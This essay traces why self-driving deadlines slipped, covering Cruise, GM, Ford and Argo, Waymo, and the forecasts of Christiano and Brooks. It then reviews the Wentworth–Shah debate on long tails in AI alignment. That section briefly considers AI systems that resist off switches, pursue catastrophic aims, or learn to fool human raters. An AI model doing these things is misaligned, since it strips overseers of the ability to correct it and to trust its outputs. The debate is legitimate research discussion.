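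Electrek (2024), citing Quinn Emanuel's findings, reported that Cruise said it had tried to share a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but that regulators received only part of it because of internet trouble. A bad connection can explain the incomplete video, but not why nobody at Cruise told the officials what the rest showed.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had not intentionally deceived the regulators. Cruise was paying the firm, so that conclusion warrants some caution. But the firm also criticized Cruise's managers for "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

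Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, thinks its authors judged Cruise by the standards of safety-critical engineering. He says conduct they called unconscionable is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of the big ones would have been. He may well be right about the industry. That would help explain why Cruise's staff acted as they did, but it does little to reassure regulators, who depend on companies for much of what they know about the driverless cars they license. If a company leaves something out of its account of a serious injury, all its earlier assurances become less credible.

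Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also faced inquiries by NHTSA, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle a case that could have brought a fine of $1.5 million. Cruise (2024) told the commission that a judge had ordered the company to attach Quinn Emanuel's report to its motion for approval of the settlement.

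It is hard to say how Cruise would have fared if it had disclosed everything immediately. The missing disclosure was only part of the DMV's stated case, and Cruise might have lost its permit on safety grounds alone because its car dragged an injured person. Waymo's later trouble with school buses and blackouts led to recalls and investigations, but its city services kept running. But none of those failures was as gruesome as Cruise's accident, so the comparison can't show how much the incomplete disclosure mattered.

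### GM's withdrawal

Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, recalled that GM's executives had insisted for more than a year that the robotaxis would return. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis. It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own and work on driver assistance for privately owned cars. Its hands-off highway system, Super Cruise, was by then on more than 20 models and logging over 10 million miles a month, though drivers still had to watch the road.

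GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to Rivard's *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (2024). S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* puts the expected saving at more than $1 billion a year.

GM attributed its exit to the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business and to an increasingly competitive market, Krisher (2024) reported in *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the view that rare situations had defeated the whole industry. Waymo's service was growing fast, and GM was leaving partly because a competitor's cars worked. The crash had made it harder for Cruise to compete, since it lost its permits and much of its leadership while Waymo, its main rival, was expanding.

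### Ford's car without a steering wheel

Ford, which had no comparable crash to explain, promised on 16 August 2016 to have a driverless car on the road within five years. It said the car would have no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, would carry passengers in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service, and would operate only in geo-fenced areas, which have fixed boundaries. This Level 4 promise was much narrower than Musk's forecasts and easier to check. Sales to consumers would come later (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*).

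MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* noted that BMW had also promised an entirely autonomous vehicle by 2021, and that Ford had until then been modest in its claims about self-driving.

Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, told Fortune (2016) that removing the driver would improve the cost of a ride service "by five or tenfold".

Ford planned to have 30 test cars in 2017 and 90 in 2018. If those 90 cars had driven day and night at 25 mph from the start of 2018 to the end of 2021, they would have covered about 80 million miles, less than a third of Kalra and Paddock's threshold for deaths. Ford therefore could not have shown by the deadline, using its announced test fleet alone, that its cars were as safe as human drivers. It could have added cars, relied on simulation or started its service with weaker evidence, as others did.

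In 2017 Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a company set up to develop self-driving systems. Volkswagen invested later, and by 2020 the two carmakers held equal stakes and together owned most of the company. Just Auto reported that when Ford first invested, it expected to bring Level 4 technology broadly to market by 2021. Ford missed that date, and on 26 October 2022 it announced that Argo would close.

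Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, explained the decision in Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). He said companies had invested an estimated $100 billion or more in Level 4 and that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its finance chief, John Lawler, said the technology for a profitable service would take much longer than the company had expected. Raymunt (2022) reported that Doug Field, who led Ford's advanced technology work, called a robotaxi for dense cities "harder than putting a man on the moon".

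Farley listed three things that still needed breakthroughs. Sensors had to become reliable and cheap. The software had to run on limited computing power so that it didn't reduce an electric car's driving time and range. And neural networks had to learn to drive more safely than humans in very complex cities. Only the third clearly concerns rare situations. A company could solve that problem and still lose money on every ride because its cars cost too much.

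He also said that Ford no longer expected "a sudden aha moment". That suggests Ford had once expected success to come from a single advance, rather than from years of work adding one nine of reliability after another. Ford may not have misjudged how hard ordinary driving was.

AutoInformed (2022) said more bluntly that Argo had failed to attract new investors and that this forced Ford's decision. The two accounts are compatible, since investors who turned Argo down may have made the same estimate of the remaining time and cost. Their refusal left Ford and Volkswagen to fund all the remaining work.

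Ford moved its spending to driver assistance and planned to hire several hundred of Argo's staff to work on it. GM did the same with Cruise's engineers two years later. Ford's choice makes sense if the last nines of reliability are expensive, because a carmaker can sell a Level 2 system without them.

Farley had spoken of profit at scale, and Waymo's growth since then does not show whether he was right. His view would look too pessimistic if he had meant that driverless services were still far off, because Waymo had already been running one for two years.

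### How much the long tail explains

Uber tested its cars in the Phoenix area, Cruise ran taxis in San Francisco, and Waymo has driven without safety drivers in both places. Their cars must have met many of the same kinds of rare situation. Uber's test car also had much of the equipment that people cite to explain Waymo's success, including lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and detailed maps of its routes. The difficulty of the streets cannot by itself explain why Waymo's programme lasted and the other two ended.

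Luck may explain some of what happened to Uber and Cruise. Each had one crash that changed the company's course, and one crash is very little evidence about a fleet's safety. Waymo could have had an equally bad one in its early years. But the weaknesses that the NTSB and Quinn Emanuel described existed regardless of how common such crashes were. An operator nobody was checking would have been a danger on any road, and managers who coordinate badly would have handled any serious accident badly.

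Argo had no such turning point, and the long tail could have affected its fate only through forecasts of how much work was left. GM faced the same calculation, with more money at stake. Suppose Cruise needed one more nine of reliability, and the previous one had taken two years at about $1 billion a year. If every nine takes equal work, the next would cost another $2 billion. If each takes ten times as much work as the last, it would cost $20 billion, and the service would still have to grow before it earned any of that back. Results from the first few nines give little evidence of which case is true, so a sensible board could stop even if its engineers were close to success.

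## What forecasters expected and why the dates slipped

Most of the forecasts so far came from companies that hoped to sell self-driving cars or rides in them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, had less at stake and also publicly predicted dates. Christiano was fairly optimistic and Brooks was sceptical.

### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that ride-hailing in self-driving cars would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. That April he put the probability at 60%. He lowered it to between 50 and 60% in mid-2017 and to under 50% by 2018. He lost in July 2023, when Phoenix was the only city that clearly met the standard.

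Looking back that month, he thought a probability of 30 to 40% would have been reasonable in 2016. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast itself. He had argued mainly that seven years is a long time and that people are too sure today's limitations will last. The people he asked in technology, academia and the self-driving industry were very sceptical, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought even 50% was crazy. He now gives such a consensus more weight because experts know of obstacles they find hard to put into words.

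He also thinks that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023 the technology and the rules were mature enough for companies to deploy cars, so the date of the tenth city depended on events that could easily have gone differently. If the right figure was 30%, the two errors are about the same size, since 60% multiplies the odds by 3.5 and 10% divides them by 3.9. But losing the bet can't show whether 30% or 10% was the better forecast. A dozen lost bets also don't count as a dozen pieces of evidence, since nearly the same event decided them all.

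On 24 February 2026 Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas by the count in its *Ready to Ride* (2026). Christiano had made his 60% forecast almost ten years earlier, with a deadline a little over seven years away.

He made a second forecast in 2023, when a reader asked how long it would now take. His median was 2.5 years, or about January 2026, until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He had first posted two years, then raised it within a minute and told readers to take the change as a sign of how stable his estimate was. Only nine of Waymo's first ten areas qualify, because Orlando, with just over 300,000 people at the 2020 census, is outside the top 50. Nashville became the tenth qualifying city when Waymo opened to the public there on 7 April 2026 (CNET, *Waymo Opens Driverless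 Rides to the Public in Nashville*, 2026).

| What counts | Tenth city | Years since April 2016 | Years since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any metropolitan area, even if Waymo admits only invited riders | 24 February 2026 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| Only the 50 largest cities, invited riders included | 7 April 2026 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| Only the 50 largest cities, with rides for anyone | 14 October 2026 | 10.5 | 3.2 |

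The last row matters because Waymo began by inviting riders from a waiting list in all four of its February cities and in Nashville. It opened Houston to anyone with the app on 21 August (Taylor, 2026, *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston*), and San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Some bettors insist that a launch be open to the public. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described a prediction market on Tesla's robotaxi launch whose terms excluded the invitation-only service in Austin.

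The date for ten of the 50 largest could arguably be earlier, 24 February, if San Jose is counted separately from the rest of Waymo's Bay Area service. Christiano's original bet therefore took 35 to 45% longer to come true than he had allowed, and his 2023 median was one to nine months too early. That later forecast was good, though he had far more evidence by then.

Some of the 2016 bets also required the service to cover more than half of the commutes within each city. His median forecast for meeting that condition was 3.5 years, or about January 2027, and that date will probably slip. Waymo's first zones in the big Texas cities covered 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026), while Houston covers more than 600.

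### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976 and ran a robotics research group at MIT, published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. In most of them, Brooks predicted that something would not happen before a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

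| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Brooks rejects San Francisco's services of 2023 because people were helping the cars |
| Such services in ten major cities, over wider areas, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, but with cars that work only as taxis |
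| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in November 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like this, but with people helping |

His date for ten cities was impressive. Ignoring the condition about cars with a second use, Waymo reached ten cities 14 months after the earliest date he allowed. But a prediction of this form fails only if something happens before the date given, so a forecaster who had written 2100 in every row would have a perfect record so far.

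Most passengers would say that the 2032 entry had failed by 2024. Brooks counts it as still open because of the remote helpers, and because he finds Waymo less flexible than a human driver about where it picks him up and drops him off.

His more recent judgements have also been too sceptical. In January 2026 he wrote that Waymo would have to double its cities that year and then quintuple them in 2027 to reach 50 before his date. It had tripled them by November, so it now has to slightly more than triple them again, which is still unlikely. He also thought that Tesla was not heading towards a real service and that its car without a steering wheel, the Cybercab, was years from realistic deployment. Tesla began driverless rides in Austin three weeks later and put the Cybercab into service that September.

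### Whether a car with remote help drives itself

Brooks argues that the promise of Level 4 was a car that needs nobody to take over, and that a car which can ask a person for help falls somewhat short of it. Waymo disagrees: "The Waymo driver is always driving," a spokesman said, as Lee reports in *Waymo’s robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*. SAE International's definitions support Waymo, since they allow remote assistance as long as the car still does the driving. Brooks has a stronger case about what people expected in 2018, because few people who heard executives promise self-driving cars would have pictured staff responding remotely to the cars' requests for help.

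Brooks had an encounter in November 2025 that illustrates the role of remote staff. A delivery truck had parked on the steep street outside his San Francisco house, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked at it until it backed up, and it tried twice more. It then sat still for a while before turning round and driving away uphill. Brooks infers that a remote worker had directed it. Waiting did no harm, but the car should have requested remote help before its second attempt.

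The dispute also matters in practice, because Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make money. He wrote that people believed humans intervened once every few miles. In the California figures that Hubbard reported later in 2026, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance once every 206 miles, though requests made without stopping might raise the rate. If each stop takes five minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, it costs $2.50. The cars drive roughly eight miles per ride, including empty miles, so at the California rate remote assistance would be a minor expense of about ten cents a ride. If the cars needed help every three miles, assistance would cost about $7 a ride.

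### Was everyone overconfident?

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that senior people in the industry had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His standard is strict, but few would meet even a looser one.

Outside company management, opinion was much more cautious. Christiano gave a seven-year forecast only a 60% chance, and the people he spoke to doubted it. Gill Pratt of Toyota said in 2017 that nobody was close to Level 5. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis for the next year, and Brooks publicly and correctly predicted that there would be none. Chris Urmson had hoped in 2015 that his son would never need a licence. By 2019 he was saying that the change would phase in over 30 to 50 years, though he still expected small deployments within five.

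Christiano's informants were a small group, and we have only his recollection of what they told him. Still, not everyone in the field was overconfident. The people who made public announcements were, and theirs are the forecasts that newspapers printed and that people remember. Some of the sceptics were overconfident too, in thinking that ten cities by 2023 was crazy and not merely unlikely. It happened less than three years after the deadline.

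Informed people still disagree. *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, a post on the blog codinghorror, announces that the programmer John Carmack has bet the blog's author $10,000, for charity, that Level 5 cars will be commercially available in major cities by 2030.

### Explanations for the delay

A date can slip because the work takes longer than a reasonable person would have expected, or because the date was unreasonable from the start. People have offered six explanations for the missed dates, and each predicts a different pattern.

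| Explanation | What it predicts | Best fit | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | Good demonstrations early, then years with a safety driver even where the law doesn't require one | Tesla, and Waymo up to 2020 | Argo AI, whose backers doubted the business as well as the software |
| Cost per vehicle | Driverless cars that work, but only in small fleets | Waymo after 2020 | Tesla |
| Regulation | Quick launches in permissive states and none elsewhere | Waymo in New York | Tesla in Texas |
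| The pandemic | One pause, starting in 2020, at every company | Waymo in 2020 and 2021 | Uber, which lost its momentum in 2018 |
| Loss of investment | Programmes that end when their backers leave, while richer ones carry on | Argo AI | Waymo |
| Statements made to attract money | Public dates far earlier than insiders' private ones | Tesla | Ford, which put $1 billion behind its date |

Comparing Tesla with Waymo helps to separate two explanations for the delays, rare cases and cost. Tesla had a huge fleet of affordable cars but could not take the driver out of any of them until 2026, so the price of a vehicle can't have been what delayed it. Waymo had taken the driver out by 2020 but drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix that year. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy thought that Waymo still ran so few cars because it lost money on them. Waymo's fleet has since grown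 to 4,000 cars, from about 1,800 in August 2025 by an estimate that Brooks quotes. Waymo designed its newest vehicle, the Ojai minivan, to cost less to operate and maintain, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026).

But these two explanations overlap. Waymo paid for lidar, detailed maps and remote staff largely to help its cars cope with situations the software might get wrong, so part of its high cost comes from dealing with rare cases.

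Regulation affected where companies launched more than when. In August 2016, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked whether any state would pass a law allowing autonomous vehicles on public roads by the end of that year, and one did (Good Judgment, 2018). Waymo's first ten metropolitan areas are in five states, and four of the ten are in Texas. A company that couldn't get into New York could go to Dallas, and Christiano's bet needed only ten cities of any kind. California did delay Waymo for a time. When the bet came due, the state's utilities commission had just postponed a vote on whether Waymo could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but this affected only one of the nine cities Waymo still needed.

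The pandemic was a major setback for ride-hailing, as Christiano said, because few people wanted to share a car with a stranger or sit where one had just been. Waymo still opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. Even if the pandemic delayed the company by two full years, Waymo would have reached ten cities in February 2024 without that delay, and Christiano would still have lost. The pandemic also can't explain deadlines missed before 2020.

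Money mattered most after the cars worked. Brooks, who does not count Tesla, points out that every American company to have run driverless taxis had a very large corporation behind it, and he expects that if Waymo and Amazon's Zoox both failed, nobody else could raise enough to continue. Waymo raised $5.6 billion to expand in 2025. It raised another $16 billion early in 2026 (Associated Press, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026) and opened ten cities that year. It is hard to say how much the money sped up progress, because investors were funding a service they could already see working.

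Executives' wish to attract money is a good explanation for the gap between what they announced and what Christiano heard in private. But Christiano wasn't raising money, and his forecast was still almost three years too early. His error came from misjudging how long the work would take.

### California's disengagement reports

If rare cases caused most of the delay, the time each tenfold improvement took should show how heavy the tail is. If resources held steady, equal times would match Karpathy's march of nines, and growing times would suggest something closer to a power law. The longest public data series comes from the annual reports that Google, and then Waymo, filed with California's DMV on test cars with safety drivers. Each reporting year ends in November, and the first began in September 2014.

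| Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 1.27 million | 114 | 11,200 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 2.33 million | 292 | 8,000 |
| 2022 | 2.9 million | 170 | 17,100 |
| 2023 | 3.7 million | 212 | 17,300 |

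Waymo's first tenfold improvement in miles per disengagement took four years, from 2015 to 2019. At the same pace, Waymo would have reached about 130,000 miles per disengagement in 2023, but it reported about 17,000. At face value, the second tenfold improvement was taking much longer than the first, as one would expect with a heavy tail.

But the answer depends on where the series stops. Someone looking in 2020 would have found steady progress of one nine every 3.6 years. That year's figure is based on only 21 disengagements, so allowing for chance, the true average distance between disengagements could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles.

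The drop in 2021 probably had more to do with the streets than the software. Waymo was then testing heavily in San Francisco, which is much harder to drive in than the suburbs around Google's headquarters. The average can also stay flat while the cars improve. Once a company trusts its cars on some streets, it can take out the safety drivers there, and those easy miles drop out of the series. The remaining test miles come from places and software that it doesn't yet trust.

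Comparisons across different definitions or companies are even less reliable. Sergey Brin's 2012 figure of 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention is better than the figure for any year in the table, yet nobody thinks Google's cars got 40 times worse by 2015. Cruise reported nearly 96,000 miles per disengagement for 2022, more than five times Waymo's figure, but lost its permits the next year.

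We therefore can't tell from the series whether each nine took as long as the one before or longer. The series does rule out the possibility that Waymo's test cars gained nine after nine quickly once they had mastered ordinary driving. It is consistent with a long tail but doesn't show how heavy the tail is.

### Dividing up the ten years

Waymo's dates give a better idea of how much rare cases can explain. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, 4.5 years after Christiano's forecast. It took another 5.4 years to expand from one metropolitan area to ten.

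Rare cases were probably the main obstacle in the first stage. Waymo had money, permissive state rules and cars that handled ordinary streets well, but it still kept employees at the wheel on most rides. The cause of the delay in the second stage is harder to identify. As of October 2020, Christiano could still have won his bet if Waymo had added nine cities in the next 33 months, a pace it later exceeded by adding ten in less than a year.

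Waymo's launches have sped up. EVMagz lists Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2024, then Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, and then four cities on a single day. If every city had its own long list of rare situations to fix, the gaps between launches would not have shrunk this much. Either most of what the cars had learned carried over to new places, or a shortage of cars and capital had held back the earlier launches. Some of the work in San Francisco must have been on rare cases, since the city was so much harder than the Phoenix suburbs, but nobody outside Waymo can say how much.

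If rare cases account for nearly all of the first stage and up to half of the second, they explain roughly 45 to 75% of the ten years. That range is a judgement and applies only to Waymo. The figure for Tesla is probably higher, because neither the price of its cars nor Texas law required it to keep monitors in its taxis.

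## The argument that alignment has a long tail too

Rare cases may have taken half or more of Waymo's ten years. They will take a similar share of the work on alignment only if the two problems have the same structure. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave reasons in April 2020 to think they do. Rohin Shah, who then wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, replied in the comments under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, and the two continued the discussion until they had identified most of their disagreements.

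### Wentworth's premises

Wentworth's reasoning applies to any task that people try to automate. It comes down to four premises:

1. Most of the value of automating the task, or most of the risk, lies in rare cases.
2. These cases are numerous and have little to do with one another, so a fix for one leaves the others as they were.
3. A team that fixes problems as they come up can fix only the ones that have come up.
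4. In any realistic amount of time, the rare cases that come up will account for only a small part of the total value or risk.

If all four are true, fixing problems as they come up can't capture most of the value or remove most of the risk. Nobody disputes that a team can fix only what it has seen. The other three are empirical claims that may be true for some tasks but not others.

Wentworth is confident about value because of his own attempts at automation. He worked at a mortgage startup, where about 90% of the conditions for approving a loan were fairly easy to automate. But most loans had something odd about them, such as alimony income or an ex-spouse on the title, so a person had to understand the whole application.

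*Alignment as Translation*, an earlier post by Wentworth, gives a more theoretical reason for AI. Suppose computing power and data become so cheap that software can model the physical world down to the last atom. People would still have to tell it what they want, such as healthy trees, but an atomic model doesn't need that concept and may not contain it. Somebody has to translate human concepts into the software's terms, which Wentworth calls the central problem of alignment. He expects translations to match people's wishes in typical cases but go wrong in an enormous number of unusual ones.

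Shah liked this view but doubted that it described the central problem. If bad translation were the main danger, he wrote in the newsletter, he would work on undo buttons and off switches. He thinks these are not enough because an AI may be optimising for something, which could give it a reason to stop people from using them.

### The fire insurer

Wentworth's first example is a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. It has a month with $5 million in claims about once a year, and one with $25 million about once a decade. In general, claims of around *N* million dollars come every *N*^1.5 months. He says the company's expected profit is negative infinity, and remains so even after it learns to prevent 95% of fires, because the expected loss comes from the rarest fires.

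His numbers don't give that result. Read "around *N* million" as at least *N* million, and let the smallest monthly total be $1 million. The chance that a month's claims reach *N* million is then 1/*N*^1.5, and the average in millions is

1 + ∫₁^∞ d*N*/*N*^1.5 = 1 + 2 = 3.

The company loses half a million dollars a month and could break even by raising its premiums by a fifth. The average claim would be infinite only if the chance of a claim reaching *N* million dollars fell no faster than 1/*N*. If the rule is instead read as giving the frequency of claims within a million-dollar band around *N*, the average is infinite, but claims of $25 million or more would arrive every two or three months rather than once a decade.

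With the finite average, the company can become profitable by preventing its smaller losses. Claims above *N* million dollars contribute 3/√*N* million dollars a month to the average, so preventing the smallest 95% of losses cuts the average from $3 million to about $1.1 million and leaves a profit of $1.4 million a month. Wentworth is right that counting fires exaggerates the progress, since the largest 5% caused 37% of the cost. To cut the cost tenfold, the company would have to prevent every fire below $100 million, and it would see a larger one only once in 83 years.

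A reader pointed out that no insurer can owe more than the value of everything it covers. Wentworth agreed that real events have limits, but said that most long tails come from large numbers of unrelated rare events with bounded consequences, so the problem is how often one or another of them occurs. He made an exception for risks to human survival, where a single event could cause the whole loss. A single event can also threaten a company's survival. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in American shares, accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real market. It fixed the mistake in about 45 minutes, but the firm was already ruined, according to a comment under the post.

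### Six subsystems out of a hundred

Wentworth's second example is closer to engineering. If any six of a car's 100 subsystems can interact to cause a failure, he counts 100⁶, or a trillion, distinct places where problems can occur. If 30% of the car's problems are like this, he argues, engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them one at a time without noticeably reducing their number.

The trillion counts the same six subsystems again for every order in which someone might list them, and it includes lists that name one subsystem twice. The number of distinct sets of six is

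100! / (6! × 94!) = 1,192,052,400.

(If the order in which the subsystems act matters, the count goes back up to about 860 billion.) Nobody can fix 1.2 billion faults by hand either, so the correction alone barely weakens the argument. The bigger problem is that a count of possible failures does not give their probability. If each set of six causes a failure once in 10¹⁸ miles, all of them together cause one failure in about 840 million miles. That is much rarer than fatal crashes among human drivers, and engineers could ignore all of these failures. Or if a thousand of the sets cause nearly all of the failures, a thousand fixes would be enough. Wentworth's conclusion depends on assuming that such interactions cause 30% of problems and that no small group of them dominates, and he offers no data for either assumption.

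One reader, drawing on experience with real cars, objected similarly that their failures look less like six subsystems interacting than like software misclassifying a woman with a bicycle. One reply was that engineers who still have such failures haven't started on the long tail. People have a backup rule, "don't hit things", that works even when they can't tell what the thing is.

### When the value appears

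Wentworth also thought that people basically never build highly reliable software by starting with a buggy program and fixing it until the problems stop, because such software needs things like complete test coverage, stress tests and sometimes formal proofs. Shah countered that the big technology companies do write buggy programs and fix them as they go, and have created a great deal of value. Wentworth accepted this but said that those companies don't need high reliability. He argued that lawsuits would have closed Google years ago if one in a hundred of its bugs had killed somebody.

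This led Shah to describe a threshold failure rate below which a product becomes worth making. The income then pays for further improvement. The threshold can be very low because some failures are unacceptable, because small rates add up over many users, or because other people can't build on something that keeps breaking. He would not use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of losing his work. In his invented figures, a product with a failure rate of 0.1% gets 1% of its potential market, one with a rate of 0.01% gets half, and one with a rate of 0.001% gets 99%.

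Nearly all the value in this example comes with the last two nines of reliability. How hard they are to reach depends on how quickly fixes reduce failures. Cutting the failure rate a hundredfold takes about seven more fixes under the halving model, but a hundred times as many fixes in total under the power law. So the value can depend on rare cases even when there are few enough of them to fix. Shah thinks testing can reach the threshold in some fields but not others, and that people usually underestimate the effort.

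Waymo's experience supports him on this point. The company passed the threshold by restricting where its cars drive and having staff help them, long before it had dealt with the whole long tail.

### An AI that is trying to cause harm

Shah expects AI systems to make stupid mistakes in rare situations, and thinks some of the mistakes may cost lives. He disagrees with Wentworth about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. His case has three steps:

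- It is very hard to cause such a catastrophe by mistake, so the systems to worry about are the ones that are trying to cause it.
- A system that succeeded would have to generalise very well, because it could not have learned from an earlier existential catastrophe.
- A system that generalises so well would also handle rare situations, or would learn to as it met them.

He compares such a system to a competent adult. If you explain a new task to one, they soon do it with few mistakes, or at least know when the risk of a mistake is too high.

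Wentworth had already questioned whether accidents are so unlikely. In *Alignment as Translation*, he imagined an AI that could design and print a virus, or set off nuclear weapons, faster than anyone could stop it. Such an AI could be deadly without any hostile aim if it did unexpected things as often as the AI systems of 2020 did. The danger of accidents therefore depends on what people let AI systems control.

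Shah himself pointed out a gap in the last step. An AI's abilities might generalise very well while its aims generalise badly, and its skill in rare situations would then make it more dangerous. He thought this was plausible but didn't think a long tail was a good reason to expect it.

Wentworth agreed that this was roughly the right objection and offered what he considered a really strong argument for it. He imagined an AI with unlimited data and computing power that predicts the future from the microscopic state of the entire universe. No system's abilities could generalise better, but somebody would still have to specify what people want, and the long tail of mistranslated cases would remain. More practically, he argued that if an AI learns human values by predicting data that do not reliably reflect them, a cleverer AI will only predict the data better. For instance, an AI trained on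 people's ratings of its answers may learn which answers fool the raters.

This proves that good prediction does not guarantee alignment, but it doesn't show how often systems that anyone could build would predict well without being aligned. Wentworth saw a strong chance that predictive ability would be enough with realistic data and computing power, but he worried that nobody had a decent model of when it would stop being enough.

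Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, have since defended the stronger claim that alignment will fall behind once a system's abilities start to generalise widely. One reason to believe them is that experience corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong aims. An engineer who misjudges a bridge's strength may see it fall, but someone with a bad aim can achieve it without ever being corrected. One reason to doubt them is that a capable system may need little extra data to acquire aims. Language models need billions of words to become fluent, but only thousands of examples of human feedback to start following instructions. That comparison is about ordinary requests, though, and doesn't show whether the same holds for rare ones.

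### Using each AI to improve the next

Before the exchange on long tails, the two had argued about whether a partial solution would lead to a full one. Shah suggested making AI systems slow and their actions reversible, so that people could check each step and undo the bad ones. He guessed this would remove about 95% of problems. Developers could then use that AI to help design one that removed 99%, and so on. Wentworth replied that removing 95% of problems might yield only a tenth of the value, and that such a weak product would help little in building its successor. He imagined the sequence going from 95% to 96% to 96.5%.

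In Shah's sequence, each round cuts the remaining problems fivefold, so seven rounds would bring them from 5% to below one in a million. In Wentworth's, each gain is half the size of the one before, and if that continues, the total never exceeds 97%.

Neither had evidence for his numbers. Shah said he had no good arguments for his intuition, and Wentworth thought the strategy was worth trying as long as nobody bet too heavily on it. Wentworth's reason for pessimism was that developers would learn what to fix by watching whether the AI did what they wanted, and would seldom see rare mistakes that way.

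By the end, Shah and Wentworth agreed on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Both thought that nobody could be confident, given what was known at the time, that AI would be aligned by default, and that the stakes justified working on alignment. Neither predicted disaster, and Wentworth put the chance that artificial general intelligence would be aligned by default at 20% or more. They still had different aims. Shah mainly wanted to avoid catastrophe, while Wentworth also wanted to unlock the full economic value of AI and expected corner cases to be the main difficulty for both goals.

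### Systems that are almost always safe

Companies have commercial reasons to want reliability, whatever they think about alignment. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance gives the example of McDonald's, which serves about 70 million people a day. Vance assumes that about one news story a year reports an employee racially abusing a customer, and that one such incident in ten makes the news. This comes to one incident in about 2.5 billion customers, a standard that a language model taking orders would have to match. When Vance worked on AI for the company's drive-throughs, the language model could not generate any text, and people had to approve every line beforehand.

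Vance sees this kind of pressure as slightly good news for alignment, because companies will pay for work on worst-case behaviour. But much of the risk from AI lies in a small number of very bad outcomes. Commercial engineering might therefore produce systems that appear safe, and almost always are, but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

The worry is reasonable, because a company hears about failures through complaints, lost sales and lawsuits, and a failure that has never happened causes none of these. Liability can turn a risk into a cost, as a comment under Wentworth's post notes, but only if people know the risk exists. *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, a 2026 post from the technical blog of Foretellix, which makes testing software for automated vehicles, points out that a bad enough crash can bankrupt a self-driving car company, which makes expensive testing rational.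 The post asks what the equivalent pressure would be for alignment.

Wentworth thinks that fixing common failures can make things worse, since it removes the warnings that a larger failure is possible. A reader asked why preventing small fires would hide the danger of a volcano. If the failures are unrelated, the reader is right, because the small ones were never a warning of the large one. Fixing the small failures does harm when they share a cause with the large one and engineers treat only the symptoms. Wentworth's worry is therefore hard to reconcile with his premise that rare cases have little to do with one another.

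### Whether driving is a special case

After he lost his bets on self-driving cars, Christiano wrote that people who expect reliability problems to delay AI in general were making too much of one example. He argued that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for humans. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the driver's most important task is to avoid mistakes in the rare ones that aren't. Most jobs depend less on vigilance. Software engineers, for example, write tests and can think about their code before anyone runs it, and the exceptional moments in their work are more often opportunities than dangers.

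This is a good argument against assuming that other jobs will take as long to automate as driving did. It is weaker when applied to alignment, because Christiano was writing about how well a system does a job, not what else it might do along the way. An AI system that writes poor code can run the tests and try again, but if it deletes a customer's only copy of its records in the process, it can't undo the mistake, just as a driver can't undo a crash. Developers also use the same model for many jobs, so the most dangerous job may determine how reliable the model has to be.

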